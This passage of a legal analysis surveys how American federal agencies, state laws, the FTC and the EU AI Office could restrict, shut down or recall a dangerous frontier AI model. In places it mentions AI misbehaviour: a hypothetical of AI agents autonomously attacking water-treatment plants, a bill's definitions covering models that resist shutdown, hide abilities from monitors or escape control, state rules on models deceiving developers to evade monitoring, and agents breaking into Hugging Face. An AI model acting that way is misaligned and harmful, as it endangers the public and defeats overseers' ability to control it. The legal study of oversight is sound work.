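Congress may soon narrow Title I. H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would extend the Act to September 2031 but allow the priorities power only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. If the bill became law, a president who wanted to use Title I against a model would first have to declare an emergency, which is a small obstacle. As of August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

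Section 708, one of the few provisions of the Act that never expire, protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the President has approved. Developers could refuse to sign such an agreement, but the Institute for Law & AI suggests that those who sign could use it to pause or limit increases in the size of their training runs, which competition law might otherwise treat as collusion.

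### Emergency economic powers

IEEPA, the statute behind most American economic sanctions, has the speed and penalties that a shutdown order would need. Once the President has declared a national emergency, he can "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" a wide range of transactions by executive order on the same day. Anyone who wilfully disobeys the order faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

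However, IEEPA applies only if the threat comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States and the restricted transaction or property involves a foreign country or foreign national. For example, if a hacking group in Russia pays for access to an American model and uses it to attack hospitals in Ohio, the President can forbid the developer from serving the group. If the hackers are Americans using an American model, neither condition is met.

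A president could go further by reading the phrase "any interest" broadly. The Act applies to property in which a foreign national has any interest. Customers around the world have contracts to use the leading American models, and foreign investors may own shares in the developers. On this reading, nearly every frontier model involves some foreign interest, so the President could regulate it.

This reading is hard to defend. A customer in Spain has a right to use the service, but that does not give her an interest in what a customer in Texas does with it. A shareholder normally owns part of a company, not its computers or software. IEEPA also separately requires a foreign threat, which this argument does not establish. A more modest use of IEEPA would regulate only the foreign side of the business. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of requiring American developers to pass a safety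 evaluation before they sell subscriptions abroad.

Biden's AI order used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in roughly this limited way, relying on a national emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to check their foreign customers' identities and report any transaction that could let a foreigner train a powerful model useful for cyberattacks. This was much less controversial than Biden's use of the Defense Production Act.

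Even where there is a foreign threat and a foreign customer, IEEPA does not let the President restrict personal communications, "information" or "informational materials". In 2020, Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, partly because people use the app to share videos and other material that the exemption protects. Legion invoked the same exemption against the June export order.

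A developer could argue that IEEPA's exemption for informational materials covers a model's answers, since they consist of text, pictures and code, and that the President therefore cannot use IEEPA to stop it from sending them abroad. The government would reply that a working hacking tool is not protected just because the model wrote it in text. It is less certain whether the exemption covers model weights, and the memorandum treats this as an open question. The exemption does not protect exports that the government already controls for certain security reasons under export law, so officials might have to use the two statutes together.

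### The Supreme Court's tariff decision

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs. Trump had relied on the statute's power to "regulate" imports, but the majority held that this did not include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

*Learning Resources* leaves the President's power to prohibit a transaction intact, because the statute includes the word "prohibit". An order banning a Russian hacking group from using Claude would be an ordinary sanction, and the decision would hardly affect it.

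The Supreme Court's ruling on IEEPA is a more serious problem for a general system of AI controls. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the principle that Congress must clearly authorise major executive decisions. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute's words was enough to decide the case. If a president used IEEPA to require safety approval for every frontier model, on the ground that each has some foreign customers, he would be claiming a large new power from general words in a 1977 statute. Justices from both groups might well reject that claim.

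### Foreign technology in the American market

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019 mainly under IEEPA, also lets the Commerce Department block transactions in information and communications technology linked to a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and Russia. Commerce must find that the technology comes from a person or company that such a country owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

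The definition of covered technology includes software and services for processing data, so it easily includes an AI model. In June 2024 Commerce used the power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Commerce could likewise stop a Chinese developer from selling Americans access to a model, or an American cloud company from hosting that model. It could probably also act against an American product made by further training a Chinese open-weight model.

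Commerce's rules cover citizens of an adversary country unless they are also American citizens or permanent residents. An official could therefore argue that the rules apply to an original model from OpenAI or Anthropic because Chinese engineers on work visas helped design it. But the same argument would apply to a great deal of American software, and a court seems very unlikely to accept it.

The process is also slow. Commerce normally gives the company an initial decision and 30 days to respond before making a final one. It gave Kaspersky about a month to stop new sales and about a hundred days to stop sending updates. That timetable was reasonable for an antivirus program that officials feared Russia might exploit someday, but it would be too slow for a model already causing damage.

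### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) lets the President close or take over communications equipment. Its wording is dated. Once the President has proclaimed a war or other national emergency, subsection (c) lets him close any radio station, as well as any device that emits radio waves within a certain frequency range and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

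The Institute for Law & AI says this definition could arguably include most of the computers and data centres that developers use, since computers emit electromagnetic radiation. On that reading, the President could declare an emergency and have officials close a data centre the same day. The condition about navigation is a serious difficulty for this reading. Congress added it in 1951 because enemy bombers might find American cities by following radio signals. A server emits faint radio noise, but no pilot could navigate by it from five miles away. The Institute also thinks the President is unlikely to use this power.

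Subsection (d) seems more promising. It lets the President close "any facility or station for wire communication", which might cover a data centre because it sends answers to customers through cables. The President must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. That condition is easier to meet in 2026 than in most recent years, because the country has been fighting Iran. The President must also think the closure necessary for national security and defence, but the text does not require the facility to be connected with the war.

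A developer would reply that its data centre is for computing, and that having cables doesn't make it a communications facility any more than having telephones makes a bank one. The government could respond by closing only the cables. This would cut off the developer's customers and everyone else who rented machines there, but the model would keep running and the developer's staff could still use it inside the building.

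A court would probably be wary of both readings. No president has used section 706 against an AI system, and if the section covered every internet-connected computer, the President could shut down most of the economy by proclamation. After *Learning Resources*, the government would need a good explanation of why Congress had given him that power without mentioning computers.

### A developer that refuses to switch off its model

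In a hypothetical emergency, AI agents running on an American company's model have begun to disable water-treatment plants in several states. The President wants the model switched off by the evening. The company, which sells remote access to the model and controls the weights, refuses. It blames a few customers and says the government has misread the evidence.

If the attackers are abroad, the President should use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to declare an emergency and prohibit both the developer and its cloud provider from giving foreign persons access to the model. An "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have much the same effect. Either measure might stop the attack, but a company that could identify its foreign customers could still serve Americans.

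The President might then try to ban American use as well, arguing that the attackers could move to accounts in American names. The developer would have a good answer, because a sale to a hospital in Iowa involves no foreigner. A judge might still tolerate such an order for a few days while investigators found the accounts, but it would be much harder to defend after a month.

If nobody abroad is involved and the agents have started attacking the plants by themselves, IEEPA and the rules on foreign technology no longer apply. The best remaining option is probably an allocation directive under the Defense Production Act, if the Act has not lapsed. Officials could say that they needed the computing power to repair the water systems, and direct the cloud provider to stop using its machines for the model.

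The government could sensibly address this order to the cloud provider even if the developer was the one refusing, because the provider has many other customers and little reason to let its executives risk prison for one of them. The order would be most vulnerable in court over its purpose. If the machines sat idle after the model was shut down, the developer could show that the government had never needed them and had used a law about supply to impose a ban.

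Section 706 would be the next choice, but only if the government were willing to cut off a whole data centre and defend a reading of the law that no court has accepted. Some weapons statutes also let the government seek an injunction. Under the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act, for instance, it can sue to stop someone from knowingly helping an organisation to develop a biological weapon. Once officials had warned a developer that terrorists were using its model for this, the developer could hardly claim ignorance. But the Institute for Law & AI found no precedent for using the Act against a general-purpose technology, and the Act would not help with threats to water plants.

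The President could also act without a statute by claiming that the Constitution lets him protect the country in an emergency. President Truman tried this in 1952 by seizing the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him, and several justices stressed that Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power. An ongoing attack is a stronger case than a strike, and Congress has never rejected a power to stop AI models, but this would still be the weakest legal basis for an order.

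Even if it were doubtful that the statute applied, the government might well be able to stop a model for the first few days of an obvious disaster. If the company ignored an order, officials would ask a federal judge to enforce it, and a judge who believed that people were about to lose clean drinking water would be reluctant to leave the model running while lawyers argued over the meaning of "allocate". The government could rely on this much less if the danger were real but disputed, because the judge would then pay more attention to whether the statute applied.

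### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors say that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, and that no existing rule requires developers to keep a working way to shut a model down. The bill has not become law, so it gives nobody any power today.

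The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict a model or shut it down after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behaviour by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds do not require any harm, and include a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding an ability from a monitoring system, or escaping control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

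The bill applies to a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. These thresholds would exempt small businesses, but also a wealthy new developer in its first year of sales, however dangerous its model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* says the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. The bill's text lets the agency update the definitions of the companies and the technology, but not of the incidents.

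A shutdown order would take effect at once. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model would stay off in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The company would have to preserve the weights and the model's activity records so that investigators could find out what happened.

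Under the bill, the Secretary could fine a company that refused to comply up to $20 million a day, but only after a hearing. The bill includes no prison terms. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court order would probably matter more to the developer than a fine it might pay months later.

The bill would work well in the water plant case if the agents were acting by themselves. That would be a loss of control under the bill's definition, whether or not a foreigner was involved, so the Secretary could act that day without citing exports, shortages or radio waves. The bill is less clear about criminals who direct a model to attack, because the model is then doing what its user wants, and the bill does not define "operator" or say whether a criminal customer counts as one.

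The bill appears to cover neither the Hugging Face breach nor the Fable 5 episode, though its sponsors say it addresses both. It excludes structured tests, which apparently rules out the Hugging Face breach. In the Fable 5 episode, nobody had died and the model had not pursued a goal of its own, so Homeland Security apparently could not have ordered a shutdown. The bill also requires an incident to have occurred already, so the Secretary could not use this power to stop a company from releasing a new model, even if a test showed that the model could cause a disaster.

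H.R. 9917 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the President signs it before then. If it expires, Lieu would have to reintroduce it. His party will by then control both the House and the Senate, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Trump could still veto the bill.

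## US states and consumer-protection regulators

The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill, but three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws lets an official or a court halt training or release because a model is dangerous. To do that, a state attorney general would have to sue under ordinary consumer or nuisance law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to rely on its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices.

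### Three state laws built on disclosure

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take much of their wording from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025).

Each law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a training run. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

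A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, unless it arranges another schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

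Developers must also report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows that the model has become materially more dangerous. The laws differ mainly in timing, audits and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
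| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
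| Filing required to develop or deploy in the state | No | Yes | Yes |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor who finds a breach can describe it and recommend changes but can't delay a release.

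Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states as well as elsewhere. But the penalties are small. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The penalty clauses also apply only to large developers, so a start-up with billions in investment but few sales could release a frontier model without the required report and not be fined under them.

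The requirement that a large developer comply with its own framework comes closest to a block. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that can help design a virus until outside experts have tested the safeguards. If it releases such a model without that testing, it breaks the law. But the company can change its framework. All three laws give it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it might drop the promise, release the model the next day and publish the change weeks later. A state could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another.

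### The release ban New York dropped

New York nearly gained the power to block deployment of a frontier model. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to National Law Review, this meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to stop a release on safety grounds.

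New York later repealed the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaces the original article with one that contains neither the ban nor the injunction clause. The original was to take effect 90 days after signing, so the ban was apparently in force for about a week in March before the amendment postponed the whole law to 2027.

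New York's amended law is broader in one respect, because it counts more risks as catastrophic. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the earlier wording covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities were a substantial factor in it. Now the developer's activities need only materially contribute to the harm, and the casualty threshold has fallen from 100 people to just over 50. However, the law only requires developers to manage and report these risks under their own rules.

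The new article contains one prohibition. From January, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Illinois will have the same rule from the same day. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, though New York's office can ask for more information and write further reporting rules. The rule resembles a licence requirement, but the law does not let the office reject a complete filing because a model is dangerous.

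A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, but only after notice and a hearing. It can end the prohibition at any time by filing the form and paying its share of the office's costs.

### What an attorney general could ask a court to do

SB 53 itself authorizes injunctions only to protect whistleblowers, who can ask a court to stop their employer from retaliating. But all three laws preserve remedies under other laws, several of which already let an attorney general seek injunctions.

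California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A court can issue an injunction against a company that "proposes to engage" in one, so the state could sue before a release. Breaking another statute counts as an unlawful practice. The attorney general could therefore argue that releasing a model in breach of the company's own framework would violate SB 53, and so the Unfair Competition Law.

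The developer would reply that the legislature chose a fine, not an injunction, as the remedy for breaking SB 53. This reply seems fairly weak, because in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed customers to base an unfair-competition claim on a federal banking statute under which they could not sue directly. SB 53 also expressly preserves other remedies. Still, the argument is untested for AI models.

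If the release would not break any statute, the attorney general would have to show that it was unfair, which usually means that its harms outweigh its benefits. This is difficult with a general-purpose model, because the same model might help a thief empty someone's bank account and help thousands of hospitals fix their software.

The state could get a temporary order before proving its whole case. California's Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that when a government sues under a law providing for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, the judge must weigh the two harms. A developer about to lose its main product could easily show such harm, so the state would need good evidence of danger.

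A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two. If the judge issues it before hearing from the company, California's rules normally require a hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good reason. A final judgment could take years. A company that ignores the order is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it and jail the managers responsible.

Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law gives the state's attorney general a similar power to seek an injunction, on five days' notice, against "repeated" or "persistent" illegality in business. An illegal act that affects more than one person can count as repeated, so a single release might be enough. From January, a clear use of this power would be against a large developer that refused to file its disclosure statement. The attorney general could ask a judge to keep the developer's models out of New York until it filed.

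In most of these cases a judge would probably order something narrower than a shutdown. A company that had not published a report would have to publish one, and a company that had skipped a safeguard might have to keep its model offline until the safeguard was in place. A state could therefore delay a release but would struggle to prevent it permanently.

A state does not need an AI statute to sue for public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as clean air, and a court can order whoever caused it to remedy it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous to children. By the same reasoning, the state might have a case against a developer that advertised a model for a use the developer knew was dangerous.

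But in *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), Illinois's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against gun makers and dealers, partly because criminals had committed the shootings. Developers would make the same argument about hackers who used their models. That argument would be weaker if a model had attacked someone by itself, because there would be no criminal to blame. Nuisance suits can also be slow. The lead-paint case began in 2000 and took 17 years to reach that appeal ruling. An early injunction would be faster, but judges are reluctant to stop a nuisance that hasn't happened yet unless they are nearly certain it will.

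The effect of an order also depends on which state obtains it. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, so a California court has clear authority over the companies and over release decisions they make there. An Illinois court would more likely order them only to stop serving people in Illinois. A developer could probably obey that order without going offline elsewhere, since it can estimate a customer's location much more easily than their nationality.

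### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek a nationwide order. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, which mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It also prohibits unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

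Deception is usually a poor legal basis for blocking a model. The FTC could make a developer withdraw a false claim about its safety checks, but the developer could keep selling the model.

The unfairness test applies to the product itself. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against a company whose website let people create cheques without properly checking that they owned the account. Fraudsters used the site to steal money. The court held that the company had also caused the harm, because it had built and run the system that made the thefts possible. The FTC could make the same argument about a developer that kept selling a model it knew criminals were using to steal from people. The developer would answer that its model does far more good than a cheque-writing website, and a judge would have to weigh that.

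The FTC's recent record suggests that it may not want to bring such a case. In December 2024 it finalised an order that stopped Rytr, an AI writing service, from selling a tool that generated customer reviews, because users could easily produce fake ones. Andrew Ferguson voted against the case as a commissioner, and was chairman when the FTC cancelled the order a year later. The FTC said that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. If the FTC would not hold a developer responsible for a tool that wrote fake reviews, it might hesitate to do so for a general-purpose model, though the harm in a hacking case could be much greater.

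To act quickly, the FTC could go to federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. It needs reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to. The judge considers how likely the FTC is to win and whether an injunction would serve the public interest. If the FTC obtains a temporary order before starting its own administrative case, it must start that case within 20 days at most or the order lapses. The administrative process is much slower, since it involves a trial, a decision by the commissioners and often an appeal.

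A company that disobeys the court's injunction is in contempt. But a first violation of section 5 usually carries no civil penalty. Penalties, now more than $50,000 per violation, generally apply when a company breaks an earlier FTC order or a specific rule.

### Settlements that deleted models

The FTC has made companies destroy AI models, which is more drastic than taking a model offline. The first well-known case involved Everalbum, a California company that ran the photo-storage app Ever. Everalbum told users it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most users. It also used some of the pictures to develop facial-recognition technology for business customers. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had built with its users' photos and videos.

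In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled an FTC case over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that they had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

In both cases the FTC objected to how the company had obtained the data. If Everalbum had told the truth, many users might have refused to let it use their faces, so deleting the models took away what the company had gained by misleading them. A frontier model may have learned to hack into banks from data its developer collected lawfully, and the FTC would then have no comparable reason to demand its deletion.

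The precedent would be much more threatening to a developer that had broken a promise not to train on customers' private conversations. The FTC could demand that it delete every model trained on those conversations. Everalbum and WW agreed to settle, but a company whose model had cost a billion dollars to train would probably fight such a demand in court, and might argue that retraining the model or paying its customers would fix the problem.

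### The industry-wide investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a New York Post report that the investigation had been under way for months. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts, and that a senior official said the agency could issue formal demands for information.

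The FTC expects to seek testimony from executives, according to a Reuters report relayed in NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. Ferguson began the investigation before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The FTC also plans to examine METR. Since METR evaluates models and doesn't sell them to the public, the agency may mainly want evidence from it.

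The FTC can ask a federal court to enforce a formal demand, but companies may continue to train and sell models while they answer it. If the documents a developer hands over showed that it knew of a serious danger while telling customers its model was safe, the FTC would have a much stronger deception case. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported on 1 October that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations or what action might follow.

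### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state AI laws by passing a federal statute, but it has not yet done so for the three frontier laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

The President can't repeal a state law by himself, but he can have the government challenge it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and to make some broadband funding conditional on states not having them.

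The Justice Department announced a new Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026. According to National Law Review, the task force takes over the work of the earlier task force, coordinates civil lawsuits the department brings over AI, and advises on bills that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Its founding memorandum is mostly about misuse by foreign governments and criminals, so how much effort the task force will put into suing states is unclear.

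The department could argue that a state law places too heavy a burden on trade between states. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Laws that mainly require developers to publish and report information should therefore have a good chance of surviving. Another state's order to stop a training run in Texas would be at greater risk, because that state would be controlling work outside its borders instead of setting conditions for sales inside them.

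If Congress passes a pre-emption statute, its wording will determine how much power the states lose. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. But the moratorium that the House passed in 2025 largely exempted laws that apply to AI and other products alike. A similar statute could end California's reporting rules and still let the state's attorney general seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. Trump's December 2025 order also told the officials drafting a federal bill not to override state laws on data-centre infrastructure, so states would probably keep control of electricity connections.

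## The EU AI Office's power to restrict or recall a model

The EU's AI Act includes an express power to take a general-purpose AI model off the market, which no American statute does. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer that refuses. It began with a much milder step, sending information requests to more than 30 companies in late August.

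### Which models have systemic risk

The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. Basic duties apply to every such model on the EU market, and stricter ones apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

One of the two ways a model can enter this category is by having "high-impact capabilities" under Article 51, meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once the developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in training, a tenth of the threshold in the three American state laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, for example because the training went badly and much smaller models perform better. If the Commission rejects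 the argument, the heavier duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. Its criteria include how autonomously the model can act, what tools it can use and how many businesses in the EU have signed up for it. This could cover a small but capable model like OpenAI's o1-mini. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but not until six months after the designation.

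Article 53 sets a provider's basic duties, which are to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"; and protect the model and the computers that run it from attack.

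Many providers demonstrate compliance through the voluntary Code of Practice. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories. The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and to withhold or withdraw the model if they are not. The Commission can't fine a company for leaving the Code, but the company would still have to comply with Article 55 in another way. Christoph (2026) adds in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies outside the Code can expect more information requests.

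### Why a release needs no approval

The AI Act doesn't require a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, whereas a company selling a new pacemaker in the EU first needs a certificate from an independent body. Once the developer has notified the Commission and assessed the risks, it can release the model immediately, even if nobody at the AI Office has read the documents. The Commission can't stop a release by not responding, as BIS can by leaving a licence application unanswered.

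The duties do give the Commission something to enforce from the first day of sales. A developer that released a powerful model without testing it would already be in breach of Article 55, so the Commission would not have to wait for an accident. (Whether the Act also reaches a model that its developer has not released is a separate dispute.)

### How the AI Office investigates

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the AI Office has "sole authority" over general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A national regulator that suspects a problem can ask the Commission to act.

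The AI Office can learn of a dangerous model from several sources. Developers must report serious incidents, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider through a channel described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026). *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) also announced a whistleblower tool and the first meeting of a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

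Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give reasons. The Commission can then use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to, and it can use them without an alert.

The European Commission says in its published answers on enforcement that the AI Office prefers to start with voluntary "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and may use its formal powers where these are not enough.

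The Commission's first formal power is to request information under Article 91. It must explain why it wants the information and set a deadline. If the answer is inadequate, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if it does not suspect the developer of breaking a rule.

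The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules for these cases, lets the Commission demand access to the weights, the source code and the host machines when it evaluates a model. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the testers' activity, so that the developer doesn't learn which weaknesses they are looking for. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

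The Commission may not have enough people to use these powers often. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The Commission can also hire outside experts for an evaluation, and according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building its own secure facilities to test the most advanced models.

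### From mitigation to recall

The current text of the Act's *Article 93* allows the European Commission to make three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, to take measures to reduce a risk (such as a better filter against hacking requests), or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

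A restriction might limit a model to approved customers, as Commerce did with Mythos 5. Presumably, withdrawal means the developer stops offering the model, and recall means it also disables the model for people who already have it. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, the finished products built around a model, but not for models.

Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. For example, a developer might promise to block anyone in the EU from using its model to scan other people's networks. Once the Commission accepts that promise by decision, the developer can't quietly drop it, whereas Anthropic apparently could drop the promises it made to Commerce in June.

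The Commission doesn't need to evaluate a model before it asks for a recall. Article 93 requires an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" only when the Commission asks for measures to reduce a risk. It sets no such condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, so the Commission could rely on an incident report or on documents obtained from the developer.

A developer would object that this makes little sense, because the Commission would need less evidence to ban a model than to ask for a better filter. The objection has some force, because EU courts read a provision in its context, and proportionality, a general principle of EU law, requires the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that works. A court might accept a recall without an evaluation after a well-documented attack on hospitals, but it would be much less likely to accept one based on a newspaper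 report.

It is also unclear whether the Commission can recall a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule. Article 93 does not mention a breach, but the Act's introductory recitals, which courts use to interpret it, treat the power as a way to enforce the provider's obligations (the passage is reproduced on SpringLex). In practice, if a model caused serious harm, the Commission could usually argue that its developer had breached Article 55 by failing to reduce the risk properly.

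### A "request" that carries a fine

Article 93 of the EU AI Act is a power to block a model, even though it lets the European Commission "request" measures, because a provider that refuses risks a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

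The same maximum fine applies to breaching the Act's obligations, ignoring an information request or giving a misleading answer, and refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for violations involving information or access, but Article 101 does not set a separate maximum for these.

Christoph calculates that the maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The fine is a weaker deterrent for a developer that earns a large share of its revenue from one model. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, €3 billion of which comes from selling one model in the EU. It would lose far more revenue by obeying an order to recall the model than the €600 million it could be fined for refusing.

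Other EU laws let the Commission penalize a company for each day it continues to disobey an order. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" but doesn't give the Commission the power to impose one. If a company kept refusing to comply with a recall, the Commission could presumably fine it again, but would have to repeat the whole procedure. The AI Act provides no prison sentences for executives who ignore a recall.

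The AI Office might also be able to act against the product instead of the model, because it has separate powers over chatbots and other systems that a developer builds on its own model. EU product-safety law lets authorities, as a last resort, have internet companies block access to a website. Blocking a chatbot this way would be drastic, and companies could still use the model through an API.

### Emergency orders

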